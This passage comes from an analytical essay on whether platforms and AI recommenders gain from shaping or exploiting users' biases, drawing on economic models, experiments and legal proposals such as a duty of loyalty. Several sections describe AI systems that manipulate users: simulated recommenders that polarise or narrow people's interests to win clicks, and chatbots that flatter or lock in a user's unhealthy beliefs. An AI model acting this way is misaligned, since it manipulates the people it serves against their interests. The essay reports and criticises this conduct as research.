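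### Why predictable users might be worth more

A company that sells predictions would be the most tempted to steer its users deliberately. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) describes a hypothetical platform that wants to sell an insurer forecasts of how much drivers use its app while driving. To demonstrate the service, the platform predicts how a sample of drivers will behave over the next week, then adjusts the number and type of notifications it sends each driver to push them towards the prediction. The insurer compares the forecasts with what happened and may buy the service because they look so accurate.

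Statisticians usually divide the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance.

Bias here means a model's systematic error, not a flaw in the user's judgement. Variance is error due to having too little data. Better models and more data can reduce bias and variance but not noise, which is the part of people's behaviour that the model's information doesn't explain. Changing people's behaviour can reduce noise. In the driving example, though, it does so by turning drivers with high predicted risk into dangerous ones, which is the opposite of what the insurer wants. The apparent accuracy may also disappear for drivers the platform isn't manipulating. Shmueli and Tafti offer no evidence that a company has done this. They aim to describe the strategy precisely enough for others to study it.

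Most feeds earn money from clicks or time spent, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that they too benefit from predictable users. In a 2019 passage quoted by Shmueli and Tafti, he wrote that the way to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like. A feed has to guess what someone wants at a given moment. If a user is in the mood for football 60 per cent of the time and cooking the rest, and clicks only on what suits his mood, an app that always shows him football gets 60 clicks for every 100 posts. If he wanted only football, it would get 100.

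Russell's argument depends on users clicking more as they become more predictable. A user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but earns an advertising company nothing. So a system that maximises clicks has a reason to make people predictable only if it can make them predictably interested in something it can show them.

### Two early simulations

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested a related idea on simulated users in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They studied when a program trained only to predict well will begin to change what it is predicting. They call an incentive to make such a change "present" if the change would improve the program's performance, "revealed" if training can lead the program to act on the incentive, and "pursued" if the program does so. An incentive can be present but hidden, for instance because the training takes account only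 of the current step.

One of their tests is a game that a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it a whole point on the next turn. A program trained only on the current turn's score should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, and varies the new copies' settings. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Copies that had cooperated on one turn scored better on the next, so they were less likely to be replaced, even though each copy was still trained only on the current turn's score.

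The researchers also built a simulated news site. Seeing an article at the top of the page always increased a user's interest in its topic. Users came back more often if the top article interested them. The researchers scored the recommender on how accurately it predicted which article each user would click.

Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The audience usually narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps, and did so faster under population-based training. This training increased the change in users' interests only when the recommender was right more than 60 per cent of the time. Less accurate recommenders caused less change under population-based training than under ordinary training.

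Krueger and colleagues designed the simulated users to be changeable, so the experiment can't show that real readers change in this way. It does show that if a company switches to a more powerful training method, its system could start to benefit from changing people, even if the target stays the same. The narrowing of the audience is harder to apply to a real business, because a company would lose revenue by driving away people it couldn't predict, while the simulated recommender lost nothing. A possible remedy is to move each program between several copies of its environment so that it can't benefit from its own earlier moves. This worked well in the simple tests but not on the news site.

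*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) tests a system that can benefit from planning ahead. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which sequences of actions earn the most reward, in this case clicks. The program made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a maximum of 75 per cent. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research into polarisation on social media.

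With left-wing users, the program spent most of the first quarter of the session identifying their politics. In the second quarter it mainly recommended right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it went back to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly gave the centrist what he already liked, because it couldn't usefully polarise him. It used the same strategy with users whose starting preferences were not in its training.

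Yet a crude alternative earned about as many clicks. It recommended sources at random for the first ten articles and then stayed with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that the program kept settling on manipulation when a less manipulative strategy worked about as well. The result also means that a company in this simulated world would have lost few clicks by forbidding manipulation.

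Both experiments are early work with simple invented users. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a basic form of reinforcement learning, not the neural networks common in industry, and acknowledge that their simulation is less informative about how such behaviour would appear in practice. Later research has turned to remedies, ways of estimating preference shifts (such as a method Carroll and others proposed in 2022), and a more general theory.

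### How far ahead the system looks

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical example in which a man, Bob, doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Exposing him to them scores −100 by his present preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each further exposure then scores +100. A system that maximises the total score over two steps only breaks even by converting him, but it gains if it maximises over three or more.

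They prove a general result for simple cases, in which a user has two possible sets of preferences and can't go back once he has changed. Let *v*₀ be the best average score per step a system can achieve while leaving him as he is, and *v*₁ an average it can achieve after changing him. If *v*₁ is greater than *v*₀, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change him, because any loss in score from changing him happens only once and the gain recurs at every later step.

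Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation works in a similar way. Showing the strongly left-wing user eight right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones loses the system 2.4 clicks on average. If that were enough to raise his chance of clicking on a left-wing article to the 75 per cent maximum, each later left-wing article would bring an extra 0.35 clicks, and the system would make up the loss after seven of them. If it had fewer than seven articles left to show him after the first eight, it would get more clicks by not trying to change him.

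But a short horizon doesn't always protect users. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust later recommendations less. A system optimised only for the next click will recommend it, while one optimised over a longer period may avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Mosseri argues that profiting from people's poor decisions is bad for a company in the long run. That is true of clickbait but not of Bob, who becomes more valuable the longer he stays.

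It also matters when the company measures the user's preferences. A recommender trained on clicks uses Bob's preferences at the moment of each click, which is why it gains from converting him to conspiracy theories. A company might instead learn his preferences once and train the system to satisfy those from then on. This protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believes in them, the system will keep recommending them, and if he begins to have doubts, its best strategy is to restore his belief.

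Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They describe a therapy chatbot that learns at the start what a patient called Charlie approves of, including some unhealthy ways of thinking, and keeps encouraging these when he might otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again every few months what he approves of may not help, because the chatbot's encouragement may have kept his answers the same.

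Judging the system by the user's final preferences is no safer, since it is then rewarded for winning him over by any means. Carroll and colleagues suggest this helps explain flattery in chatbots trained on people's ratings. They compare eight possible objectives, and each either risks rewarding influence that people wouldn't want or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the best policy.

### When each is worth most

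Whether a company gains by changing a user depends on how long the extra profit lasts. Let *C* be the profit it loses while changing him, including the risk that he leaves, and let *b* be the extra profit per month afterwards. If *k* is again the share of users who leave each month, the change is worthwhile when *b*/*k* is greater than *C*. Suppose a feed loses $2 by showing someone things he doesn't yet like, then earns an extra 20 cents a month from him. It gains only if he is expected to stay more than ten months. If the new taste wears off, he has to stay even longer.

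A company gains most from changing its users' tastes when those users stay for years and the new tastes last and earn more than the old ones. It also helps if rivals can't satisfy the new tastes equally well, since otherwise the company pays to create demand that others can serve.

A bias that users already have costs the company nothing to create and earns money from the first day. Keeping it is more profitable than changing users when they come and go quickly, or when trying to change them might drive them away. But the bias has to last without much help, and a mistaken belief has to persist despite the user's own experience, as gloss (a product's misleading appeal) does in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

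Predictable users are worth most to a company that sells forecasts, or to one with so many items that its main difficulty is finding the right one for each person. But predictability doesn't always serve a company's other interests. A man who closes the video app after exactly 35 minutes every evening is easier to predict than one who stays for anything between 20 and 100, but he sees fewer ads on average.

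A company can easily preserve a user's bias and still predict what the user will do, because a bias is an error in a consistent direction. If autoplay reliably keeps a user watching for 60 minutes, the company knows roughly how many ads he will see and has no need to change him. Showing him only the kind of clip he has always watched preserves both his habit and the accuracy of the company's predictions.

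The feed may have influenced him even if he seems just the same a year later. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. If he would otherwise have tired of the clips by then, the feed has, by their definition, influenced him by keeping him as he was.

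## What limits the gain from users' mistakes?

A company profits from a user's bias only while he keeps using its product. If the bias makes him leave sooner, the company may earn more by correcting it.

### Users who leave

The man in the earlier example spends 60 minutes a day on a feed but would choose 35. Suppose that every minute earns the same and that he brings in $16 a quarter, as Meta's average daily user did at the end of 2025. If 5 per cent of users like him leave each month, he stays for 20 months on average and earns the company about $107. Debiasing him cuts his monthly revenue from $5.33 to $3.11, so he would have to stay for more than 34 months to earn as much. The break-even churn rate is

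5% × 35/60 ≈ 2.9% a month.

Correcting the bias therefore pays only if it prevents more than two in five departures.

Dividing revenue by churn ignores the fact that money is worth less the later it arrives. If the company discounts future revenue by 1 per cent a month, churn has to fall below 2.5 per cent. But the 25 minutes the user regrets may be worth less to advertisers than the other 35. If they earn half as much per minute, a fall to 3.7 per cent is enough without discounting. The formula also leaves out the cost of replacing a user who leaves and the effect on friends who came to see his posts. Nor does it show whether debiasing would lower churn at all. Someone who uses a feed less may feel better about it and stay, or he may lose the habit and leave.

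Users who leave may also come back, for example by reinstalling an app they deleted. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models a platform whose users can return. Each item the platform shows brings in some revenue and changes the user's satisfaction, and the most lucrative item may annoy him. An active user stays for the next period with probability *f*(*x*), which rises with his accumulated satisfaction *x*. A user who has left returns with the lower probability (1 − *c*) × *f*(*x*), where *c*, called friction, is between 0 and 1. While he is away, the platform can't earn from him or raise his satisfaction.

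An example with invented numbers shows how much friction matters. Suppose better content raises an active user's chance of staying another day from 90 to 95 per cent, and the platform discounts revenue by 1 per cent a day.

| | Lapsed users return as readily as active users stay (*c* = 0) | Lapsed users never return (*c* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue if 90% stay | 90 days' worth | 9 days' worth |
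| Total revenue if 95% stay | 95 days' worth | 17 days' worth |
| Largest cut in daily revenue worth accepting | 5% | 45% |

Debiasing the man reduces his use by 42 per cent. If it improved his chance of staying by this much, the company would gain from debiasing him when lapsed users never return, but not when they return easily. Calvano and colleagues find that friction usually lowers a platform's revenue but can increase how much people use it, because the platform then has more reason to keep them satisfied. They say push notifications reduce friction, so a company that gets better at calling people back has less reason to avoid annoying them.

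This limit works only if dissatisfied users stay away. It doesn't apply to someone who regrets every evening on the app but opens it again the next day.

### What long experiments show

Even a company that wants to know whether it is driving people away may not find out from an ordinary test. In their study of Google search ads, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain that if one group of users sees more ads than another, the difference in clicks mixes the immediate effect of the ads with any change in the users themselves. They therefore showed both groups the same ads again after several months, so that any remaining difference had to come from what people had learned. To track this learning as it happened, they also compared people who saw the new version every day with people who usually saw the old one and were switched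 to the new one for a single day.

According to *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), users learned to ignore ads after seeing poor ones and clicked more after seeing good ones. The effect depended on the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they linked to. It was so strong on phones that Google cut the number of ads there by about half over two years. Google reported that this was good for both the business and users, though a short test could have favoured showing more ads.

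This is a company's account of its own success, and it concerns tiresome ads, not biases. Google's search ads also depend on clicks for revenue, so an ad that people ignore earns little. But a feed whose advertisers pay by the view can keep earning from people who have stopped looking at the ads, at least until the advertisers notice.

Many companies still test changes for only days or weeks, according to *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024), a study of the music service Pandora. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry experience, reports that when Pandora changed how much advertising it played, the effects could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. When YouTube made its home page recommendations more varied, more people watched at least one video a day, and this effect also grew over a test of more than four months. A company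 that judges changes after two weeks will tend to underestimate both what it loses by annoying people and what it gains by pleasing them.

Still, the losses can be small even when a company counts them properly. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan's *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which more than five million users of an Android app store saw between one and six sponsored results. Showing more ads raised revenue by up to 43 per cent and cut daily engagement by up to 2.2 per cent. Even if that loss doubled over a year, it would be small compared with the gain.

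In a field experiment with 1,810 Facebook users, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) found that hiding 82 per cent of the ads increased time on the platform by only 6 per cent. They argue in *Social media advertising loads as prices* that people react less to ads than to prices. If people barely cut back because of a nuisance they can all see, a user who hasn't noticed his own bias is even less likely to leave because the company exploits it.

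### A rival with a healthier feed

Users might leave more readily if they had somewhere better to go. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models two social media platforms, a dominant incumbent and a challenger. Each chooses what share of its feed to fill with harmful content, meaning content that makes people spend more time on the platform but leaves them worse off. Only rational users, not naive ones, take this harm into account when choosing a platform. If both feeds were equally harmful, everyone would prefer the incumbent, though perhaps only very slightly.

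In one of the paper's numerical examples, a user spends 8 units of time on the incumbent if everything it shows is harmful and 6 if nothing is. If it shows only harmful content, the incumbent keeps only the naive users. Without a rival, it could keep everyone by reducing the harmful share to 70 per cent, at which a rational user is only just willing to join. But the entrant could lure rational users away from that feed. To be sure of keeping them, the incumbent has to cut the harmful share to 46 per cent, which matches what they would get from an entrant that shows no harmful content. The total time the incumbent collects from 100 potential users is as follows.

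| Rational users in 100 | All harmful, naive users only | 70% harmful, everyone (without a rival) | 46% harmful, everyone (with a rival) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 760 | 740 | 693 |
| 10 | 720 | 740 | 693 |
| 20 | 640 | 740 | 693 |

When only five users in 100 are rational, the incumbent does best to give them up and show the other 95 as much harmful content as it can, whether or not it faces an entrant. If it does, the five join the entrant, which fills 18 per cent of its feed with harmful content, just enough to leave them no better off than if they had joined neither platform.

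A regulator can't help users here by weakening the incumbent, for instance by letting people take their data to the entrant. If the entrant's ordinary content improves, the entrant can raise its share of harmful content, say from 18 to 26 per cent, and still keep the rational users, who gain nothing. The naive users don't switch.

With ten rational users, competition makes users worse off. A monopolist would cut the harmful share to 70 per cent to keep everyone. With this rival in the market, the incumbent would have to cut it to 46 per cent, and it would rather lose the ten. Neither platform has a single best choice, so both vary what they show, but the incumbent usually shows only harmful content. A weaker rival would have been better for users, because the incumbent could have kept all ten with a smaller cut.

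Raising awareness works better. When 20 users are rational, the incumbent cuts the harmful share to 46 per cent, which benefits both naive and rational users. But everyone now joins the incumbent, leaving the entrant with no users even though it shows no harmful content. Banchio and colleagues warn that an entrant with fixed costs might then close. If it closed, the incumbent in the example could raise the harmful share back to 70 per cent.

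In this example, the incumbent shows only harmful content when fewer than about 8 per cent of users are rational, and moderates content to keep all users when the share exceeds 13 or 14 per cent. The numbers are illustrative, so these thresholds are not estimates for any real platform, but the order of events is more informative. Helping the entrant doesn't benefit users until enough of them take the harm into account, and past a certain point it can do damage.

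A legal limit on harmful content can give a platform reason to go far below that limit. With ten rational users, a maximum of 80 per cent reduces what the incumbent can collect from the naive users to 684, but it can get 693 by lowering harmful content to 46 per cent and keeping everyone. Banchio and colleagues show that such limits also make it more likely that one platform ends up with the whole market.

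Their naive users stay naive however badly the incumbent treats them, whereas in Balzer and Young's model worse treatment makes more people see through it. "Awareness" also covers different things. A warning label may help a user who doesn't know that a feed is bad for them. Banchio and colleagues suggest that commitment devices or protective default settings would be more useful for a user who knows but can't stop.

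### Competition for scarce time

Competition can harm users even if none of them is naive. In *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022), users know exactly how addictive each platform is before they join. A more addictive platform is less pleasant to belong to, but once users have joined, each extra minute appeals to them more. They can join several platforms and divide their limited time between them.

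The effect of competition depends on how tight that limit is. In the example below, a user would choose to spend 0.69 units of time on a single platform with no addictive features.

| Time available | | One platform | Two platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | Addictiveness | 0 | 0.09 |
| | User's gain | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 1.00 | Addictiveness | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| | User's gain | 0 | 0.07 |

Competition can make platforms more or less addictive, depending on how much time users have. When users' time is scarce, a single platform already gets all of it and gains nothing by becoming addictive. Two platforms each become somewhat addictive to take time from the other, which leaves users worse off. When users have time to spare, addictive features get them to spend more of it on the platform, so a monopolist adds these features until users are only just willing to join. Two competing platforms add fewer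 of them because users could drop one platform and spend their time on the other.

A limit on daily use, like those some governments have imposed on young people's gaming, can therefore help even a fully rational user. Cutting his available time from 1.00 to 0.69 raises his gain from 0 to 0.15 with one platform, and from 0.07 to 0.11 with two. Ichihashi and Kim also consider platforms that must spend money to become more addictive. If this costs enough, all of them would earn more by agreeing on a limit, since each is paying for features that mostly cancel out the others'. If platforms charge a flat price and earn nothing from attention, they make their services as good as they can, though users may still be worse off because of what they pay.

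In Banchio and colleagues' model, competition does harm when it splits the market and leaves naive users with a platform that has no reason to restrain itself. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, the harm comes from platforms competing for the same person's time, so educating that person would not remove it. Users in this model can protect themselves only by not joining, because it doesn't include the option of joining and then using the platform cautiously.

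### Users who train the algorithm

A cautious user can try to train the feed to show him what he wants. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* calculates how far ahead he must think for this to be worthwhile. In its model, he decides deliberately whether to open a clip, but how long he watches depends on impulse.

Suppose a feed can show the man strangers quarrelling, which is worth 8 to him on reflection, or football, which is worth 10. Quarrels hold him for 10 minutes a clip and football for 8, so a feed that wants minutes will show him quarrels. If he refuses to open a quarrel, he gives up 8 now in return for football later. Over five recommendations he gets 40 either way, from five quarrels or from one refusal and four football clips. He therefore has to care about more than five recommendations for the refusal to pay. In general, the critical horizon is

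*r*(football) / [*r*(football) − *r*(quarrels)],

where *r* is what a clip is worth to him. If quarrels were worth 9, the horizon would be ten recommendations, so the temptations hardest to train away are the ones that are nearly as good as the real thing. A user who doesn't look that far ahead does best to watch whatever he gets, and he ends up serving the algorithm's aim instead of the other way round. (This applies when too few other people share his tastes to change what the feed shows by default.)

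A button for showing disinterest shortens the horizon considerably, even if we assume that each press is a small nuisance worth 0.4. The man can press it at every quarrel and still watch just under four in five of them. Quarrels then bring the feed slightly less of his time than football would, so the feed switches to football once it has identified him. His first recommendation is now worth about 6 (four fifths of 8, less 0.4) instead of nothing. The next recommendation is football, and he breaks even after two recommendations instead of five.

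However, the button has to work, and the company decides whether it does. A man who cares about only three or four recommendations will watch quarrels for 10 minutes each if there is no button, and football for 8 minutes each if there is one. A company that sells his minutes to advertisers would rather not give him the button. The model also assumes that he knows what each kind of clip is worth to him. A naive user may not know, and he won't press a button to remove clips he believes he wants.

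Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, give companies a reason to offer such controls anyway. People who manage a feed through their clicks give the company misleading data. Someone may ignore a post he likes for fear of getting fifty more. If the company starts measuring how long he pauses over each post instead of relying on likes, he may change how he scrolls once he hears about it. Cen and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which more than half of the users consciously adapted their behaviour in this way.

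In Cen and colleagues' model, a platform can gain at first when users adapt their behaviour to its algorithm. If its interests are close enough to theirs, it learns things from their signals that it would otherwise have missed. But when the platform changes its algorithm, their data no longer predict what they will do, because they were reacting to the old one. Even a more flexible model of its users, which would normally improve its recommendations, can then leave the platform worse off. The researchers recommend giving users a choice of algorithms and better ways to give feedback, so that they have no need to disguise what they like.

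Users who have noticed a reason to distrust a company therefore give it lower-quality data, but the data from naive users remain as useful as before.

### Regulators, courts and a duty of loyalty

The law can reduce the gain even if users don't notice their mistakes. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. Banchio and colleagues write that the Commission was concerned that infinite scroll, autoplay and push recommendations could encourage compulsive use and weaken self-control, including among minors and vulnerable adults. In April they still described the finding as preliminary, which means it sets out the regulator's case but doesn't itself impose a penalty. The Commission also opened formal proceedings against the online retailer Shein in February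 2026, partly over design aimed at engagement.

Australia has banned under-16s from social media. Banchio and colleagues suggest that this might also help older users. If young users are more often naive, banning them leaves a larger share of rational users, which gives platforms more reason to moderate what they show.

The Los Angeles trial whose verdict Meta intends to appeal began in January 2026. It was California's first test trial in a group of cases about adolescents' addiction to social media. Meta's share of the award is $4.2 million, about what it earned from advertising every ten minutes in late 2025. By the figures above, a user's 25 unwanted minutes a day bring in about $27 a year. An award this size would cancel that gain only if Meta had to pay one every year for roughly every 160,000 such users, so the verdict matters mostly for what it implies about the other cases.

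The plaintiff in that trial had to show that the products had harmed her, but a duty of loyalty would not depend on harm. Lange argues that companies that develop AI assistants owe their users such a duty, as a fiduciary does. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must use his judgement in the interests of a person who depends on it.

Lange's argument starts from three features of long-term use. The developer controls how the assistant behaves, users can't check how the developer trained it, and they rely on it more as they tell it more about themselves. He thinks the developer is a fiduciary because it has also undertaken to act for the user. Control alone wouldn't be enough, since employers have a good deal of control over their employees' interests without being fiduciaries. The developer gives this undertaking through the product's design, because an assistant that seems attentive and concerned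 invites people to rely on it. Lange points out that the law can treat such an undertaking as binding even where the contract disclaims it.

A fiduciary must remove a conflict of interest if possible. Otherwise he must keep it from affecting his judgement, and if he can't do that either, he must stop the activity. For a chatbot company, Lange proposes separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who decide how the chatbot behaves, with independent reviewers and a record of the reasons for each decision. He expects this to be harder than in finance, where an adviser's commission is separate from her advice. A developer may be training the chatbot on the very measure that earns it money. If nobody can find a way to separate the chatbot's training from that incentive, Lange concludes, the developer must stop optimising for that measure.

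Khan and Pozen, whom Lange cites, had already criticised a broader proposal to treat online services in general as "information fiduciaries". They argued that the conflict of interest is built into the business, that nobody could enforce the duty on such a scale, and that the label might displace stronger measures. Lange responds by limiting the duty to assistants that people use over long periods, and by offering it as an addition to regulation and competition policy. The duty would therefore not cover the man's video feed. Lange also leaves the objection about enforcement largely unanswered, because he prescribes arrangements inside companies rather than remedies that a user could seek in court.

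Another objection comes from Easterbrook and Fischel's view that fiduciary duties are only the contract terms the parties would have agreed on if they had bargained. A company might then argue that users of a free chatbot would have accepted some pressure to stay in return for not paying. Lange sets this dispute aside, although it matters a good deal.

He also states the duty in two ways that are not quite consistent. In one place, loyalty forbids a developer to act on commercial motives where this "exclusively" trades the user's interests against the developer's. In another, the conflict of interest is itself a breach, whatever its effects. Suppose a chatbot ends its replies by hinting at one more thing it could explain. The feature would pass the first test because some users like the hint, but it would fail the second if the company kept it because it lengthens conversations.

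## Can behaviour show whether a choice comes from a bias or a preference?

A company that accepted Lange's duty of loyalty would still have to work out what its users want, mostly from what they click, watch and type. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a company acting in good faith can get this wrong. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that some biased users behave exactly like unbiased ones, so a company can't tell them apart however long it observes them.

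### How a well-meaning platform can harm its users

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of an impulsive and a reflective self, *q* is again the chance that the reflective self still wants more after an item. *p*, which they call the moreishness of the content, is the chance that the impulsive self moves straight on to the next item. The value of a session also depends on *v*, the average value of an item to the reflective self, and on *W*, what that self could have gained by spending the time on something else.

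The user gains *v* − *W* from each item until he has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and loses *W* on each of the *p*/(1 − *p*) items he watches after that. On average, therefore,

net gain = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*),

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*).

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if he expects to gain. The platform observes how long sessions last, but not what they are worth. In the invented figures below, *v* is 1.6 and *W* is 1.

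| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Net gain per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Holds his interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4.8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish again | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Holding his interest for longer and making the feed more moreish both lengthen sessions from 5 items to 8, but the first change benefits him and the second reduces his gain to zero. A platform that sincerely wants to please him, but judges its success by session length and can vary only moreishness, will keep raising *p* for as long as sessions get longer. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that sessions are longest exactly where the user gains nothing. Beyond that point, in the last row, a visit would last 9 items and leave him worse off by 1, so he stops coming, and engagement drops to zero after climbing steadily.

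Appealing to the impulsive self can still benefit the user. If the more moreish videos are also better, so that *v* is 1.6 + 0.8*p*, raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 lengthens sessions from 5 items to 6 and increases the user's gain from 3 to 4. After that, sessions keep lengthening while the gain shrinks. When *p* reaches about 0.87, the user watches between 11 and 12 items and gains nothing.

Even without moreishness, the most engaging feed may not be the best one. A feed can hold a user's interest for longer while giving him less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If *v* is 1.2 and *q* is 0.9, he watches 10 items and gains 2, whereas on the original feed he watches 5 and gains 3. The platform wastes his time without any bias on his side, as in Hébert and Zhong's model.

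Longer sessions do mean better-off users if nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything on it is worth about the same. Suppose *p* never exceeds *α*, and *v* always lies within *β* of some typical value *v*₀. Kleinberg and colleagues show that choosing the most engaging feed then costs the user at most

2*βT* + *α*(*v*₀ + *β*)/(1 − *α*),

where *T* is the length of a session on the feed that would be best for him. If *α* is 0.05, *β* is 0.02, *v*₀ is 1.6 and *T* is 5, he loses at most 0.29 out of a gain of about 3. A library of university lectures might meet these conditions. An app that mixes lectures with celebrity gossip probably doesn't, and the platform can't check from session lengths alone.

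### Other evidence a platform can collect

A platform can estimate *p* by asking people how long they meant to stay. In the model, the overrun is *p*/(1 − *p*) items, so if the man in the earlier example watches one-minute clips, his 25 unwanted minutes imply that *p* is about 0.96. Surveying satisfaction at the end of each session can show whether *p* or *q* is larger. Once sessions are long enough, satisfaction rises with length if *q* is larger and falls if *p* is larger.

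Counting visitors also helps, because people differ in what else they could be doing. Someone for whom *W* is 1.1 would gain 2.5 from the original feed in the table but lose 0.8 on the feed where *p* is 0.75, so he would leave. A platform that looks only at the average session would miss his departure, because the average includes only people who still visit.

Design changes can also help show whether a choice comes from a bias or a preference. A suggested break gives the reflective self a chance to take over. Someone who still wants to watch will carry on, so if many people leave as soon as a break appears, the content was probably moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a similar test with autoplay. If it lengthens viewing of gossip videos far more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. They add that such conclusions depend on the designer's understanding of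 how a feature affects people, which can't come from the data alone.

The same behaviour can mean different things in different situations. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* gives the example of a listener who loves a certain singer but finds her distracting at work. Listening to her all afternoon is a mistake on a working day but what he wants on a day off. A long chatbot conversation may be good for a student who is learning but a nuisance for an engineer who needed a quick answer. A therapy chatbot that keeps affirming its user may prolong conversations while delaying his progress.

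### Why data are never enough on their own

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any behaviour fits any set of preferences, given a suitable account of how the person pursues them. For example, three different explanations predict that a man will watch videos for 60 minutes: he wants to watch for 60 minutes and is good at getting what he wants, he wants to watch for 35 but has weak self-control, or he hates videos and reliably does the opposite of what he wants.

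People usually choose between explanations by preferring the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. An account with realistic human weaknesses is more complicated than one in which the man simply wants whatever he does. It is also no simpler than one in which he has the opposite preferences and consistently acts against them. (This part of the argument is less formal, because how simple an explanation is depends on the language it is written in.) A company that looks for the simplest account of its data will therefore tend to conclude that its users have no biases. To reach any other conclusion, it has to assume something about which of their choices reflect what they really want. Kleinberg and colleagues openly assume that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones.

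Behaviour can reveal what someone prefers on deliberation if we make the right assumption about how he chooses. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models every choice as influenced by both a deliberate system of thought and a second system, so someone's choice between two options doesn't reveal which one he prefers on deliberation. But an analyst who also sees him choose from menus of three can recover his deliberate ranking, because the choices follow one of six patterns and each pattern fits only one ranking of the three options. This works only if people choose in the way the model describes.

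A company might also serve users better without measuring their welfare. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes and Kanoria, 2024) finds that ranking items by engagement can greatly reduce users' welfare. It also finds that a patient platform can get close to the best possible engagement and welfare by recommending popular items alongside some risky ones, which a user may turn out to value highly. The platform must know how welfare relates to choices, though, which again requires an assumption about users.

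### A user who misperceives what happens

Biechy and colleagues study someone who misperceives how well his choices turn out. Unlike someone with weak self-control, he has no conflict between two selves. He repeatedly picks one of several options, each with a fixed success rate he doesn't know. Each time, he randomly draws a success rate for every option from his current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw, so he mostly picks what seems to have worked but sometimes tries something else. He then updates his beliefs correctly from what he thinks happened. An observer, such as an AI system trying to learn what he wants, sees his choices but not the real or perceived outcomes.

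A bias is static if the chance of misperceiving an outcome doesn't depend on what the user already believes. Let *u* be the chance that he takes a success for a success, and *v* now the chance that he takes a failure for one. An option that really succeeds at rate *μ* then seems to him to succeed at rate

*uμ* + *v*(1 − *μ*).

For example, a man uses a chatbot to repair his spreadsheets and can choose between a quick setting and a thorough one. He recognises every repair that works, but he mistakes half of the failed ones for successes because the chatbot always sounds confident. So *u* is 1 and *v* is 0.5.

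| Setting | Real success rate | Failures he takes for successes | Success rate he perceives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 20% | Half of 80% | 60% |
| Thorough | 60% | Half of 40% | 80% |

An unbiased woman might have easier spreadsheets, so that the two settings really do work 60 and 80 per cent of the time for her. If he and she start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule, they have the same chance of choosing each setting first. After the same choice, they are equally likely to see a success, and the same result changes their beliefs in the same way. Their next choices therefore have the same odds, as do all later ones. Any sequence of choices is exactly as likely to come from him as from her, however long the observer watches.

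Biechy and colleagues checked this in simulations, where standard statistical classifiers did no better than chance after 800 choices. The theorem requires this result, so the simulations confirm the calculation but provide no evidence about people.

The man still comes to favour the thorough setting, so his bias does limited harm while he is choosing only between the two settings. It hurts him if he compares the chatbot with a colleague who fixes 70 per cent of spreadsheets, because he judges the colleague's results accurately but thinks the chatbot fixes 80 per cent. A stronger bias can reverse his ranking of the settings. If he recognised only 30 per cent of successes and mistook 80 per cent of failures for successes, the quick setting would seem to work 70 per cent of the time and the thorough one 50 per cent. He would settle on the quick setting, which fails four times in five, and his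 choices would look the same as those of someone for whom it was better.

### The confirmation trap

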